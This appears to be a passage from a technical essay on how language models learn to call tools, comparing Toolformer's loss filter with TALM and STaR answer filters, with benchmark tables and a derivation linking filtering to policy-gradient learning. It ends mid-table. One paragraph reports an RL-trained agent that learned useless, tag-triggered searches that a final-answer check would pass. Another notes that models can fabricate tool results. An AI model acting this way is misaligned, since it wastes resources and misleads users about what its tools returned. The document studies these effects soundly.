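The loss filter is a well-designed test of whether a result affects prediction, because it holds the text and the model fixed and changes only the call and its result. TALM's answer filter makes no such comparison, so it cannot rule out that the model would have reached the same correct answer without the tool. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*. They keep a coding model's questions to a stronger model only from repairs that succeeded, and note that this does not establish that the question caused the success.

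Prediction is a narrow goal, though, because the filter favors results that match the text of a web page, even when the page is wrong. If a page gives the wrong length for the Nile and the tool repeats the error, the call scores as well as it would if both were right. If the tool gives the correct length instead, that answer makes the page's next words less likely, and the filter drops the call. LaMDA's crowdworkers, by contrast, used search to correct errors, as when they looked up Rafael Nadal's age and changed 31 to 35. Searches that expose errors are among the most valuable kinds of tool call, and a loss filter on uncorrected text will tend to remove them.

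How often this happens depends on how often the source text contains errors that the tool would catch. Such errors are probably rare for arithmetic and well-known facts, so agreement with the text is a reasonable substitute for truth there. Agreement is less reliable for facts that change, because a current search result may contradict a page that was right when its author wrote it. The calendar avoids this problem by returning the document's own date.

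A user wants the whole answer to be correct, but the filter measures prediction of only the five tokens after the call. A search that supplies background for an entire paragraph may not help predict its first five tokens. The filter also scores each call separately, so a search and a question-answering call that both return the Nile's length can both pass, even though the second adds nothing to the first. A call that is useful only for preparing a later call can't pass, because the next five tokens don't depend on it.

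Finally, the margin does not depend on how much computation a call takes. Schick and colleagues list a related limitation of their method, which is that Toolformer ignores this computation when deciding whether to call a tool. A calendar call takes almost no computation and a call to the question-answering system runs a model with billions of parameters, yet both have a margin of 1.0. The calculator and translator have a lower margin because examples were scarce, and any match with the computation they need is accidental. A simple remedy would be to raise the margin for tools that need more computation, so that their calls had to improve the prediction by more. The designer would then have to decide how much computing time a given drop in loss is worth, with no guidance from the text.

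Many tool calls use resources without changing the answer. *ToolGate* (2026) measured this in agents that handle both images and text by making them pick an answer option just before and just after each tool call. 11.8% of calls turned a wrong choice into a correct one, 9.9% did the reverse, and in the remaining 78.3% the agent picked the same option both times.

This test is coarser than Toolformer's because a result can raise the probability of the correct option without changing the agent's choice. It also misses benefits that appear only in later steps. Even so, harmful calls were nearly as common as helpful ones. *ToolGate* then added a controller that decides before each call whether to allow it, which cut the average number of calls per task from 2.73 to 1.02. Most of the calls it prevented would have left the answer unchanged.

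A filter can also test for more than one thing. Jiang and colleagues rewrite each of the coding model's questions to name fewer private files and functions. They then rerun the repair from the same point with the new question, and train on the rewrite only if it discloses less than the original and the repair still succeeds. Toolformer could similarly have combined its margin with a limit on cost or a check against a trusted source. But checking against a trusted source would have required reference data for each tool, and the loss filter was appealing partly because it worked on any text without such data.

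## Fine-tuning on the kept calls and measuring the gain

After filtering, the surviving calls go back into the texts they came from. For a call c with result r at position i, the program builds the new text

x* = x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, e(c, r), xᵢ, …, xₙ,

where e(c, r) is the call written out with its brackets, arrow and result. The original words stay as they were. Each tool had its own run up to this point, and merging combines them, so a document can end up with a calculator call in one sentence and a Wikipedia search in the next.

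Schick and colleagues dropped every text in which no call had survived. Each remaining text also has up to about a thousand positions without a call, which teach the model when not to make one. A call would have suited some of these positions, but the model never proposed it or it narrowly missed the margin. Fine-tuning still teaches the model not to make a call there.

### Training GPT-J

The team used at most 25,000 examples per tool. At the margins they had chosen, this cap affected only Wikipedia search, which had 60,974. The cap reduced Wikipedia search's share of the examples from 57% to about 35%. The calculator supplied only about 5% of the roughly 71,000 examples that remained.

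The team trained GPT-J for up to 2,000 steps on eight A100 graphics processors. Each step used 128 texts of at most 1,024 tokens, so a full run went through the dataset between three and four times. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the parameters, rose to 0.00001 over the first tenth of training. Every 500 steps, the team measured perplexity on 1,000 other CCNet texts, and they kept the version with the lowest perplexity. Selecting by perplexity avoided tuning the model to the benchmarks, but the chosen version may not have been the best at using tools.

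### Tool results in the training loss

When training a model on text that contains tool results, developers can mask the results, which keeps them in the model's input but leaves them out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to generate them. The Toolformer paper mentions no masking and describes a standard language modelling objective on the merged texts, so the results very probably counted towards the loss like all other tokens.

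In that case, GPT-J also practised writing "0.29" after "400 / 1400 →", although the calculator always supplies that number when the model is in use. Some of this practice was wasted. Wikipedia passages are much longer than the search queries that retrieve them, so part of the training went into reproducing those passages. The calendar's output was often impossible to predict, because the text before the call may give no clue to the page's date.

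A model trained this way also learns to invent plausible results. This does no harm as long as the software stops the model at the arrow. Otherwise, the model would presumably write its own result and continue as though a tool had returned it.

Training on results may have improved the model's arithmetic, since a calculator call with its result is also an arithmetic problem with its answer. The fine-tuned model did better on word problems than GPT-J even when it could not call any tool, and Schick and colleagues suspect that the many calls and results in its training data were the reason. They did not train a version with the results masked to test this.

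### How the model ran on the benchmarks

The evaluations used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each position, with one exception. If the token that opens a call was among the ten most likely, the software chose it even when another token ranked higher. The model then wrote the call up to the arrow, the software inserted the tool's reply, and greedy decoding resumed.

The top-ten rule made the model call tools much more often, and the scores below were measured with that rule in place. The rule may have been necessary because calls are rare in the training texts, so even where a call would help, an ordinary word will often be more likely than an opening bracket.

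The software also allowed only one call per input, because the model might otherwise have kept calling tools without ever answering. This ruled out any solution that needs two tools in turn.

All tests were zero-shot. For word problems, the prompt was just the problem followed by "The answer is", and the first number the model wrote usually counted as its answer. For factual questions, the correct answer had to appear in the first 20 words of the output. These rules are lenient, but they applied to every model.

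### The controls

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with three other versions of GPT-J: the original model, a version fine-tuned on CCNet text without API calls, and Toolformer with calls disabled. They disabled calls by setting the probability of the token that opens a call to zero. They also tested the original GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger than GPT-J and was not trained to follow instructions.

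Scores on ASDiv, a collection of math word problems, show what each control is for. GPT-J scored 7.5%. Fine-tuning on plain web text raised this to 9.6%, so the text accounts for about 2 points. Toolformer with calls disabled scored 14.8%, and the further 5 points seem to come from training on calls and their results. With calls enabled, the same model scored 40.4% on the same prompt, so the calls made during the test account for the difference of 25.6 points.

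The comparison between the plain-text version and the disabled one is harder to interpret. As the paper describes the datasets, the plain-text version could also train on documents that were left out of Toolformer's dataset because none of their API calls survived filtering. The remaining documents may have contained more arithmetic, so some of those 5 points could come from the choice of texts.

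The following table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Benchmark | GPT-J | GPT-J, plain text | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Web Questions | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
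| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| TempLAMA (changing facts) | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| DATESET (dates) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

### Where the tools helped

T-REx asks a model to complete a short statement with a missing fact. Toolformer could not search Wikipedia on this test, because the statements came from there, and it nearly always used the question-answering tool instead. Tool calls raised its score by 18.6 points and put it well ahead of GPT-3, but the question-answering tool was itself a language model with 11 billion parameters. The result shows that GPT-J had learned to ask another model usable questions, but the score compared with GPT-3's came from both models working together.

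Toolformer beat GPT-3 on word problems, but Codex had already scored far higher on ASDiv with a few examples in its prompt. In the zero-shot test, a model without a calculator had almost no room for intermediate steps because it had to give a number right after "The answer is". Toolformer could do those steps inside the calculator call. The test therefore shows that Toolformer could turn a word problem into a calculation without being told to, but it gives little evidence of how Toolformer would have compared with a model that writes out its reasoning.

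The gains were smallest on TriviaQA. Toolformer beat the original GPT-J by 4.9 points, but only 2.1 came from making calls, and GPT-3 was still 17.1 points ahead. The team had disabled the question-answering tool because it would have made the task trivial, so the model had to rely on Wikipedia search. Schick and colleagues blame the simple search engine, which often returned poor matches, and the model's inability to rephrase a failed query or look at further results. GPT-J could also already answer many of the questions, so searching helped less. On Web Questions, where it could answer far fewer, calls added 7.4 points.

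### Dates and languages

The team created DATESET, the benchmark of date questions that GPT-3 did poorly on, by generating 9,400 questions from templates and 500 randomly chosen "current" dates. Toolformer scored 27.3%, a large improvement that came from the calendar. But the benchmark is not very hard once the date is known, since 4,000 of the questions are about a day no more than two days from the current one. A model that knows the date must still be able to count forwards or backwards from it. Toolformer called the calendar on 54.8% of the questions and got at most about half of those right.

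TempLAMA tests facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. Toolformer's calls raised its score by 3.6 points, but almost none of them used the calendar. A good strategy would be to get the date and then ask about the player on that date. Toolformer could not do this because it was limited to one call, and its training data had no examples of one call using another's result.

The multilingual test, MLQA, gave mixed results. The model reads an English paragraph and answers a question about it in another language, so it should help to translate the question into English. The last column shows how well GPT-J did when the question was in English to begin with:

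| Language of the question | GPT-J | GPT-J, plain text | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-J, English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 15.2 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| German | 16.5 | 14.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 27.0 |
| Hindi | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.9 |
| Vietnamese | 8.2 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 23.3 |
| Chinese | 18.2 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 23.1 |
| Arabic | 8.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 23.6 |

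API calls raised Toolformer's scores in every language, but by less than 2 points. In German, Chinese and Arabic, Toolformer did worse than the GPT-J it started from. Schick and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fine-tuning text. The version fine-tuned on plain text without calls supports this explanation, since it also lost 3.6 points in Arabic. GPT-3 is not a useful comparison here. It scored 0.1% in Arabic, mostly because it did not answer in English as instructed.

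Judging by the last column, a good translation could have raised the Arabic score from about 3% to about 24%, yet the translation calls added only 0.6 points. Either the translations were poor or the model made little use of them. The model had only about 3,000 translation examples to learn from, taken from mixed-language web pages that look quite different from exam questions.

### Effects on ordinary text prediction

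Fine-tuning on text containing bracketed tool calls and their replies could have made GPT-J worse at predicting normal text. Schick and colleagues checked this on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on 10,000 CCNet documents held out of training. With calls disabled, Toolformer had a perplexity of 10.3 on WikiText and 10.5 on CCNet, the same as the version fine-tuned on plain text, so the calls did no measurable damage.

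The original GPT-J had scored 9.9 on WikiText and 10.6 on CCNet, so fine-tuning made the model slightly worse on Wikipedia articles, with or without calls in the data. The test did not detect the losses in Arabic and German, and it does not measure how well the model predicts text when it can call tools. That would require considering every call the model might make at every position, which is not feasible.

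### Model size

The team repeated the experiment with four of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which have 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The tools were question answering, the calculator and Wikipedia search. The two smallest models scored about the same with and without tools, and a clear benefit appeared only at around 775 million parameters. The exception was Wikipedia search, which helped smaller models too, perhaps because it is easy to use.

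The team tested no models between 355 and 775 million parameters, so the threshold is approximate. The scores also don't show which part of the task was too hard for the small models. They may have called tools at the wrong places, written bad inputs, or failed to use good results.

Above that size, the models got better both at answering without tools and at using them, so the gap remained large up to GPT-J. But the benefit may not last as models get better. In the conference version of the paper, Schick and colleagues also applied the method to Meta's LLaMA, a more capable model of about GPT-J's size, and found that weaker tools such as Wikipedia search no longer helped. A search engine that returns the wrong passage half the time may help a model that knows little, but it can distract one that already knows the answer.

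### Attempts to reproduce the results

No independent team appears to have repeated the GPT-J experiments in full. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists two attempts that began in February 2023. One, toolformer-pytorch, had its last recorded change that December, and its to-do list still included connecting it to GPT-J and training it from end to end. The other was last changed on 10 March 2023, and its owner then archived it.

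The closest thing to a retest comes from Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning*, who used Toolformer as a baseline for a method of their own. It is only partly independent, as Dwivedi-Yu had worked on Toolformer. They applied the method to LLaMA-2, a successor to LLaMA, in its 7-billion-parameter version. They compared it with the same model given eight worked examples in its prompt, and with a version fine-tuned on worked solutions, mostly from GSM8K. Neither of these used a tool:

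| Benchmark | Eight examples in the prompt | Toolformer | Fine-tuned on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.38 | 17.59 | 35.33 |
| ASDiv | 47.85 | 48.55 | 57.18 |
| SVAMP | 38.40 | 37.10 | 48.20 |
| MAWPS | 60.53 | 59.81 | 73.03 |

Toolformer scored almost the same as prompting, and slightly worse on two of the four benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the original result, because the model was different and the baselines did not include Toolformer with calls disabled. Even so, LLaMA-2 prompted without a calculator scored higher on ASDiv than GPT-J had with a calculator.

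The explanation in the 2024 paper is that Toolformer does not learn to plan connected calls, in which one result goes into the next calculation. This fits GSM8K, where nearly all the problems take several steps. It fits ASDiv less well, because the ASDiv problems used for training needed only one step. On ASDiv, I think it is more likely that LLaMA-2 could already do most of the arithmetic and failed mainly at working out what to calculate. A calculator does not help with that, but worked solutions teach it directly. They beat Toolformer by 9 to 18 points without any tool.

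## Keeping the calls that lead to a correct answer

Toolformer's filter doesn't check whether a model has answered a question correctly, because ordinary web text has no reference answers. Nine months earlier, *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) had introduced a method, developed at Google, that was based on this check, the answer filter.

### One round of TALM

TALM needs two datasets. The task set contains problems and their answers but nothing about tools. The much smaller seed set contains complete tool uses, each with a problem, a tool input, the tool's result and a final answer. A round has five steps:

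1. Fine-tune the model on the tool uses collected so far. At the start, these are just the seed set.
2. For each problem in the task set, have the model write up to 600 tool inputs. It draws each token at random from the 40 most likely ones, according to their probabilities.
3. Run the tool on each input, append the result, and have the model write an answer.
4. Keep the sequence if its answer differs from the known answer by less than a threshold.
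5. Add the kept sequences to the collection and begin the next round.

One of the two benchmarks was MathQA, a set of about 30,000 word problems, with a solver that evaluates formulas as the tool. In the paper's example, Lily scores 85, 88 and 95 in three subjects, and the problem asks for her average. The known answer is 89.33. The table shows the paper's own tool use, followed by three invented ones, with an assumed threshold of 0.01:

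| Formula | Solver's result | Model's answer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide(Add(85, Add(88, 95)), 3) | 89.3333333333 | 89.33 | Yes |
| Divide(Add(85, 95), 2) | 90 | 90 | No |
| Add(85, Add(88, 95)) | 268 | 268 | No |
| Divide(Add(85, Add(88, 95)), 3) | 89.3333333333 | 89 | No |

The formula in the last row is correct, but the filter rejects it because the model rounded the result badly. The filter can also keep a wrong formula. If Lily's scores had been 85, 90 and 95, the formula in the second row would have ignored one of her subjects but still given the correct average of 90, and the filter would have kept it.

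Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the kept formula given the problem, and of the answer given the problem, formula and result. The result does not count towards the loss, so TALM is never trained to write the solver's output, whereas GPT-J very probably was in Toolformer.

### What TALM achieved

Parisi and colleagues used T5, a family of Google language models, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Their seed set for MathQA had about 2,000 examples. MathQA already included formulas written by crowdworkers, so the team took a random tenth of the training problems and kept those whose formula gave the listed answer.

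Only about 70% of the formulas in MathQA produce the dataset's listed answer. Inspection of the others showed that sometimes the formula was wrong and sometimes the answer was. A wrong answer is especially harmful to this method because the filter then rejects every correct formula and keeps any that happens to produce the wrong answer.

The second benchmark was Natural Questions, which has about 300,000 training questions from real users. The seed set had only 150 examples, and the tool was a keyword search. In one example from the paper, the model answers a question about when brewers add hops by searching for "brewing process" and copying "The boiling process" from the returned passage. The team removed yes/no questions because random guessing would have inflated the scores.

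On both benchmarks, models of every size tested improved substantially after a single round, compared with training on the seed set alone, and continued to improve over three rounds. On Natural Questions, even the 220-million-parameter model with search beat the 3-billion-parameter model without it.

That comparison favors the method because the search index held only passages that the dataset marks as containing the answers to its questions. A real search engine has to find such a passage among millions that don't answer any of them. The larger model had no passages at all. The paper also has no control that searches for the question as written, so it is hard to tell how much the learned queries contributed.

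The gains over successive rounds are better evidence for self-training, because the tool stayed the same. But each round also gave the model many more examples of turning a passage into an answer. With a seed set of 150, that practice must have helped on its own, so some of the improvement may not have come from better searches.

### STaR applies the same rule to reasoning

Two months before TALM, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied an answer filter, without tools, to the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A prompt with about ten worked examples gets the model to reason through each question in a training set. The program keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer, fine-tunes the model on it, and uses the fine-tuned model to produce the next batch. Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting.

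This loop stops improving the model once it can't solve any new training questions, because it learns nothing from failed attempts. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. With the hint, the model may write reasoning it could not have found on its own. Toolformer's annotation has the same weakness, because the model can see the later text when it adds calls.

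STaR used GPT-J, the model behind Toolformer. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems:

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

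On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored 73.0% and is about 30 times larger. The STaR model trained on 86.7% of the questions, while the model fine-tuned on answers alone used all of them. The hints hardly helped on GSM8K, where they added only 0.5% of the training set.

CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model with worthless reasoning still passes the filter about 20% of the time. The paper lists several kept rationales that are not really arguments, including some that just assert that the answer has whatever property the question asks about. Even so, the filter seems to have improved the reasoning on average. Crowdworkers compared explanations for questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to prefer the ones from after training.

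When Zelikman and colleagues let the model choose less likely tokens more often, it reached more correct answers through bad reasoning. On addition problems, its written working eventually became meaningless. TALM sampled even more randomly and made up to 600 attempts per problem, which should have produced more of these false successes. It was probably less prone to them because a solver, rather than the model, did the arithmetic, and because a number like 89.33 is much harder to guess than the right choice among five options.

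### Why this is a restricted form of reinforcement learning

Parisi and colleagues remark that their procedure is a special case of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and STaR makes a similar point. A policy-gradient method estimates which small change to a model's parameters would raise its average reward fastest, and makes that change. The link to filtering takes only a few lines to derive.

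Let τ be everything the model writes for a given problem, so in TALM a tool input and an answer. Let R(τ) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A model with parameters θ writes τ with probability π(τ), and its success rate is

ρ = Σ π(τ) · R(τ), summed over all possible τ.

The gradient ∇ρ is the direction in which changing θ raises ρ fastest. Since ∇π(τ) = π(τ) · ∇log π(τ),

∇ρ = Σ π(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log π(τ).

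Every failed attempt drops out of this sum because its reward is 0. The remaining weights add up to ρ, so taking out that factor leaves an average over the successful attempts:

∇ρ = ρ · E[∇log π(τ) | R(τ) = 1].

Fine-tuning on the kept samples raises their log-probability, so it moves the model in the direction of the average on the right. The two updates therefore point the same way and differ only in length. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this identity for sequences with any number of actions.

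The argument still holds when the model calls a tool, because the probability that the tool returns a given result doesn't depend on θ and so has zero gradient. TALM is therefore right to leave tool results out of the loss. Training on them would add a term unrelated to the reward.

The identity has conditions, however, and TALM and STaR break most of them:

- The samples must come from the current model at its own probabilities. TALM draws only from the 40 most likely tokens, and it goes on training on the seed examples and on samples from earlier rounds. STaR decodes greedily, and its hints change what the model writes.
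- Every success must count equally. A problem with 300 successes then has 100 times the influence of a problem with 3. Keeping one success per problem would instead follow the gradient of the summed logarithms of the success rates, which gives hard problems more weight.
- The model may take only one step before it draws new samples. Both methods take many.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a proof that helps to explain why the extra steps still work. Let π₀ and ρ₀ be the model's probabilities and success rate at the time of sampling. Because u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive number u,

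ρ ≥ ρ₀ + Σ π₀(τ) · R(τ) · log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)).

The proof assumes that the updated model gives no probability to outputs that the sampling model could not produce. Fine-tuning on the kept samples raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the success rate. The two sides are equal at the first step, but the bound can become looser as the updated model moves away from the sampling model.

Reusing samples can speed up learning. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that chooses among K fixed options. Suppose the model initially chooses the best option with a small probability x. If it resamples after every step, it can stay stuck on worse options for on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps. If it resamples only about every 1/x steps, it needs on the order of (1/x) · log(1/x) steps. With three options and x = 0.01,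 that is roughly 10,000 steps against 460, ignoring constant factors. The analysis assumes exact averages over unlimited samples, so these numbers do not carry over to a language model, but infrequent resampling can have advantages over RL.

The more serious restriction is that the model learns only from successes. According to *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026), repeated filtering converges, in a broad class of problems, to the best behaviour that uses only actions the starting model already takes. A language model gives almost every sequence some probability, so in practice the limit is the number of samples. In 600 attempts, a correct call that the model writes once in 100 tries is almost certain to appear, but one that it writes once in 10,000 tries has about a 6% chance.

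Discarding failures also keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training on failures with a negative weight can ruin a model, because nothing limits how far training can push down their log-probability. Without failures, the training objective has an upper limit.

### The answer filter and the loss filter compared

The answer filter needs far more labelled data than Toolformer's method, which used two to five handwritten examples per tool and no answers. TALM needed an answer for every training problem and 150 to 2,000 demonstrations. Answers are often already available because researchers have collected large sets of them for other purposes. The demonstrations may also be avoidable. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with written descriptions of the tools, with mixed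 results.

Keeping only calls that lead to a correct answer also has narrower coverage, because it requires questions with checkable answers, which excludes most of what people write. Every TALM training sequence contains a call to the tool its designers chose for the task, so the model doesn't practise choosing a tool or working without one. Schick and colleagues criticised TALM as task-specific for this kind of reason.

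In return, the answer filter measures something closer to what users want. If a web page contains a mistake, Toolformer drops a search that returns the correct fact, because the result doesn't help predict the page's text. TALM keeps that search if it leads to the right answer and the answer key is correct. The answer filter can also handle several calls in a row. When the final answer is correct, it keeps even a search that only prepares the next one, which the loss filter would drop. TALM made only one call per problem, but ReAct applied the same rule to multi-step attempts, using those with correct answers as fine-tuning data.

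Longer sequences make the filter less precise, though, because it keeps or discards the whole attempt. A pointless third search is kept if the other four calls still lead to a correct answer. Successes also become rare. If each of five steps goes right half the time, only about 3% of attempts pass.

The loss filter has its clearest advantage in screening out false positives, because the answer filter has no baseline without the tool. Suppose a model searches in half of its attempts at a question and answers correctly 90% of the time either way. Half of the kept attempts will then contain a search, so training neither encourages nor discourages the useless call. If the model were right only 60% of the time without searching, searches would make up 60% of the kept attempts. Russo shows that, in general, filtering on success changes behaviour only to the extent that the choice of action affects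 the success rate.

Useless calls can become more common if they happen to accompany correct answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by RL, rewarding correct final answers. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, and each of these began with a tag that looked like the label of a web index. The agent learned to search when it saw the tag. On GSM8K problems, which need no search, it searched 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a check on final answers would have passed most of these searches.

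Later projects have added further tests to the answer filter. *WebWatcher* (2025) has GPT-4o review each step of a successful attempt, because a correct answer may be a lucky guess. It also discards attempts with fewer than three tool calls, which could favour attempts with unnecessary calls. *AdaVDR* (2026) removes calls from successful attempts if the base model can produce the same result without them. *OpenVisTool* (2026) first requires an attempt to end in an acceptable answer, then requires its calls and results to bring a measured improvement of at least 0.1. When measuring that improvement, the program hides the reasoning and final answer of the model that made the attempt, since they would reveal the solution.

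## When the trained models call tools and when they do not

On the benchmarks, Toolformer almost always called a tool. It did so for 98.1% of the T-REx statements and every question in Web Questions, even though it could complete about a third of the T-REx statements correctly without a call. Much of this tool use came from the decoding rule for those tests, which opened a call whenever the call token was among the ten most likely next tokens.

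### How the decoding rule raised the call rate

Schick and colleagues reran both benchmarks with stricter versions of the rule. Under ordinary greedy decoding, a call opens only if its token is the single most likely one. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers:

| Benchmark | A call opens if its token is | Call rate | All examples | Examples with a call | Examples left alone |
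|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | Disabled | 0% | 34.9 | – | 34.9 |
| T-REx | The most likely | 40.3% | 47.8 | 53.0 | 44.3 |
| T-REx | In the top three | 82.8% | 52.9 | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| T-REx | In the top ten | 98.1% | 53.5 | 54.0 | 22.5 |
| Web Questions | Disabled | 0% | 18.9 | – | 18.9 |
| Web Questions | The most likely | 8.5% | 19.3 | 17.1 | 19.9 |
| Web Questions | In the top three | 99.3% | 26.3 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
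| Web Questions | In the top ten | 100% | 26.3 | 26.4 | – |

On Web Questions, the model called a tool in 8.5% of its answers when the call token had to be the most likely token, and in 99.3% when it only had to be among the top three. The call token must therefore have ranked second or third at some position in nearly every answer, since one such position is enough to start a call. The near-constant calling on this benchmark comes almost entirely from the decoding rule. On T-REx, the model called tools more often under the stricter rule, but the looser rule still more than doubled the rate.

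The looser rule made Toolformer more accurate. On Web Questions, tools added 7.4 points under the looser rule but only 0.4 under ordinary greedy decoding. On T-REx, the gains were 18.6 and 12.9 points.

The decoding rule only forces the model to open a call. The model then writes the tool's name and the input itself. It called the calculator on 97.9% of the word problems, so it had learned which tool suits arithmetic, even though the rule strongly affected how often it called a tool. It used Wikipedia search for 99.3% of the examples in the factual question sets, but this is weaker evidence of good choices because the team had disabled the question-answering tool there.

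### Which examples the model left alone

Under greedy decoding, Toolformer correctly completed 44.3% of the T-REx statements on which it made no tool call, compared with 34.9% of the whole set when calls were disabled. These figures are comparable because disabling calls doesn't change an output that contained none. So the model tended not to make calls on statements it could complete by itself, and Schick and colleagues describe it as calibrated to some extent.

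The same figures imply that the model would have been right on about 21% of the statements where it made a call if it had had no tools, compared with 53.0% with calls. The statements where it made no call are 59.7% of the set and contribute 0.597 × 44.3 = 26.4 of the 34.9 points scored without tools. The other 40.3% contribute the remaining 8.5 points, and 8.5 / 0.403 is about 21%. Under greedy decoding, most calls therefore went to statements that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

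The model probably learned this from the loss filter, because the calls the filter kept were at positions where GPT-J's own predictions were poor. No experiment in the paper separates the effect of the filter from that of the sampling step, but the result is what we would expect if the filter worked as intended.

The selectivity disappears as the rule loosens. Under the top-three rule, Toolformer called a tool on another 42.5% of the T-REx statements, and by the same calculation it could have completed about half of these correctly without one. On the few statements where it still made no call, its accuracy was 29.0%, below the no-call average.

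I suspect this happens because the rule depends on the call token's rank, not its probability. When the model is confident of an answer, one token gets nearly all the probability, so the call token can rank second with only 1%. Many plausible words may rank above it when the model is unsure. The rule can therefore add calls where the model needs them least. A minimum probability, like the 5% threshold for choosing positions during annotation, might have kept more of the selectivity.

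The extra calls also became less valuable on T-REx. Compared with making no calls, greedy decoding gained 32 correct answers for every 100 statements that received a call. The top-three rule gained about 12 more for every 100 additional statements that received one, and the top-ten rule about 4.

On Web Questions, the model had the opposite fault and made far too few calls. Under greedy decoding it made no call on 91.5% of the questions, and it got four fifths of those wrong. It did choose its few calls sensibly, since without a tool it would have answered only about 8% of those questions correctly. (This is approximate because the published figures for that row don't quite add up.) So "calibrated" is true only of how the model ranked the questions, because its threshold for making a call was too high.

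### Habits that differ between tools

Even with the top-ten rule, Toolformer sometimes failed to call tools that would have helped. On the multilingual question set, it called the translator for 63.8% to 94.9% of the questions in five languages, but for only 7.3% of those in Hindi. Yet translation could have helped most with Hindi, judging by how much better GPT-J did when the questions were in English.

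Schick and colleagues don't explain the Hindi figure. A plausible reason is that GPT-J could barely read Hindi. To produce a training example, it had to recognise a foreign phrase, copy it into a call and then benefit from the translation. It may have managed all three for few Hindi phrases. If so, a drawback of self-annotation is that a model's weaknesses limit the examples from which it could learn to compensate for them.

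The calendar shows a similar contrast. Toolformer called it for 54.8% of the date questions in DATESET but for only 0.2% of the changing facts in TempLAMA. A good explanation is that the loss filter keeps a calendar call when the date helps predict the next five tokens, which happens before a weekday or a date. A statement such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" continues with the name of a club, which today's date does little to predict. The model therefore learned to fetch the date where a date comes next, rather than wherever the answer depends on it.

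The model still made no calendar call on 45.2% of the DATESET questions, although every one of them requires the current date. The calendar's training examples came from ordinary web pages, which probably contained few questions like "What day of the week was it 30 days ago?", so the model had to learn to use the calendar from a different kind of text.

### Habits the model never acquired

Toolformer sampled the calls for each tool independently, so it never learned to pass one tool's result to another. The limit of one call per input also prevented this during the tests. The top-ten rule probably made such a limit more necessary, since the call token can easily rank in the top ten again right after a result.

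The model also does not change its search terms and try again when a search fails, as a person would. To learn to do this, it would need training texts in which a failed search comes before a better one, but the loss filter removes failed searches. The remaining examples are mostly searches followed immediately by words they helped to predict.

The decision to call a tool also doesn't depend on how much computation the call requires. On T-REx, allowing a call when the token that starts it ranked in the top ten, instead of the top three, sent questions to an 11-billion-parameter model for another 15.3% of the statements, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points.

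Schick and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of the input often affected whether their models called a tool. The decision to call is a next-token prediction, and such predictions shift with phrasing. A published call rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and decoding rule, and a different prompt might give a quite different rate.

### Llama 3 trained on its own correct answers

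Toolformer's tool-calling habits come from the loss filter and one particular kind of text. Luo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how an answer filter affects calling habits, because they fine-tuned the same model on data it had generated itself, with and without tool calls. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

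A prompt described a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator, without examples of their use. For each question, the model first wrote whether it would use its own knowledge or a tool. It could request tools only once, but could request several together. The team ran this prompt on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and 7,473 GSM8K problems and kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer. From these they built three training sets: attempts with a tool call, attempts without one, and a mixture of both. The training loss excluded the tools' replies.

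The table gives accuracy on the validation questions in percent, with the number of calls per 100 answers in brackets. The number in brackets is close to a call rate, but an answer with two calls counts twice. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google, and PopQA contains questions about little-known subjects. The model was not trained on either set.

| Version of the model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | NQ-Open | PopQA |
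|---|---|---|---|---|
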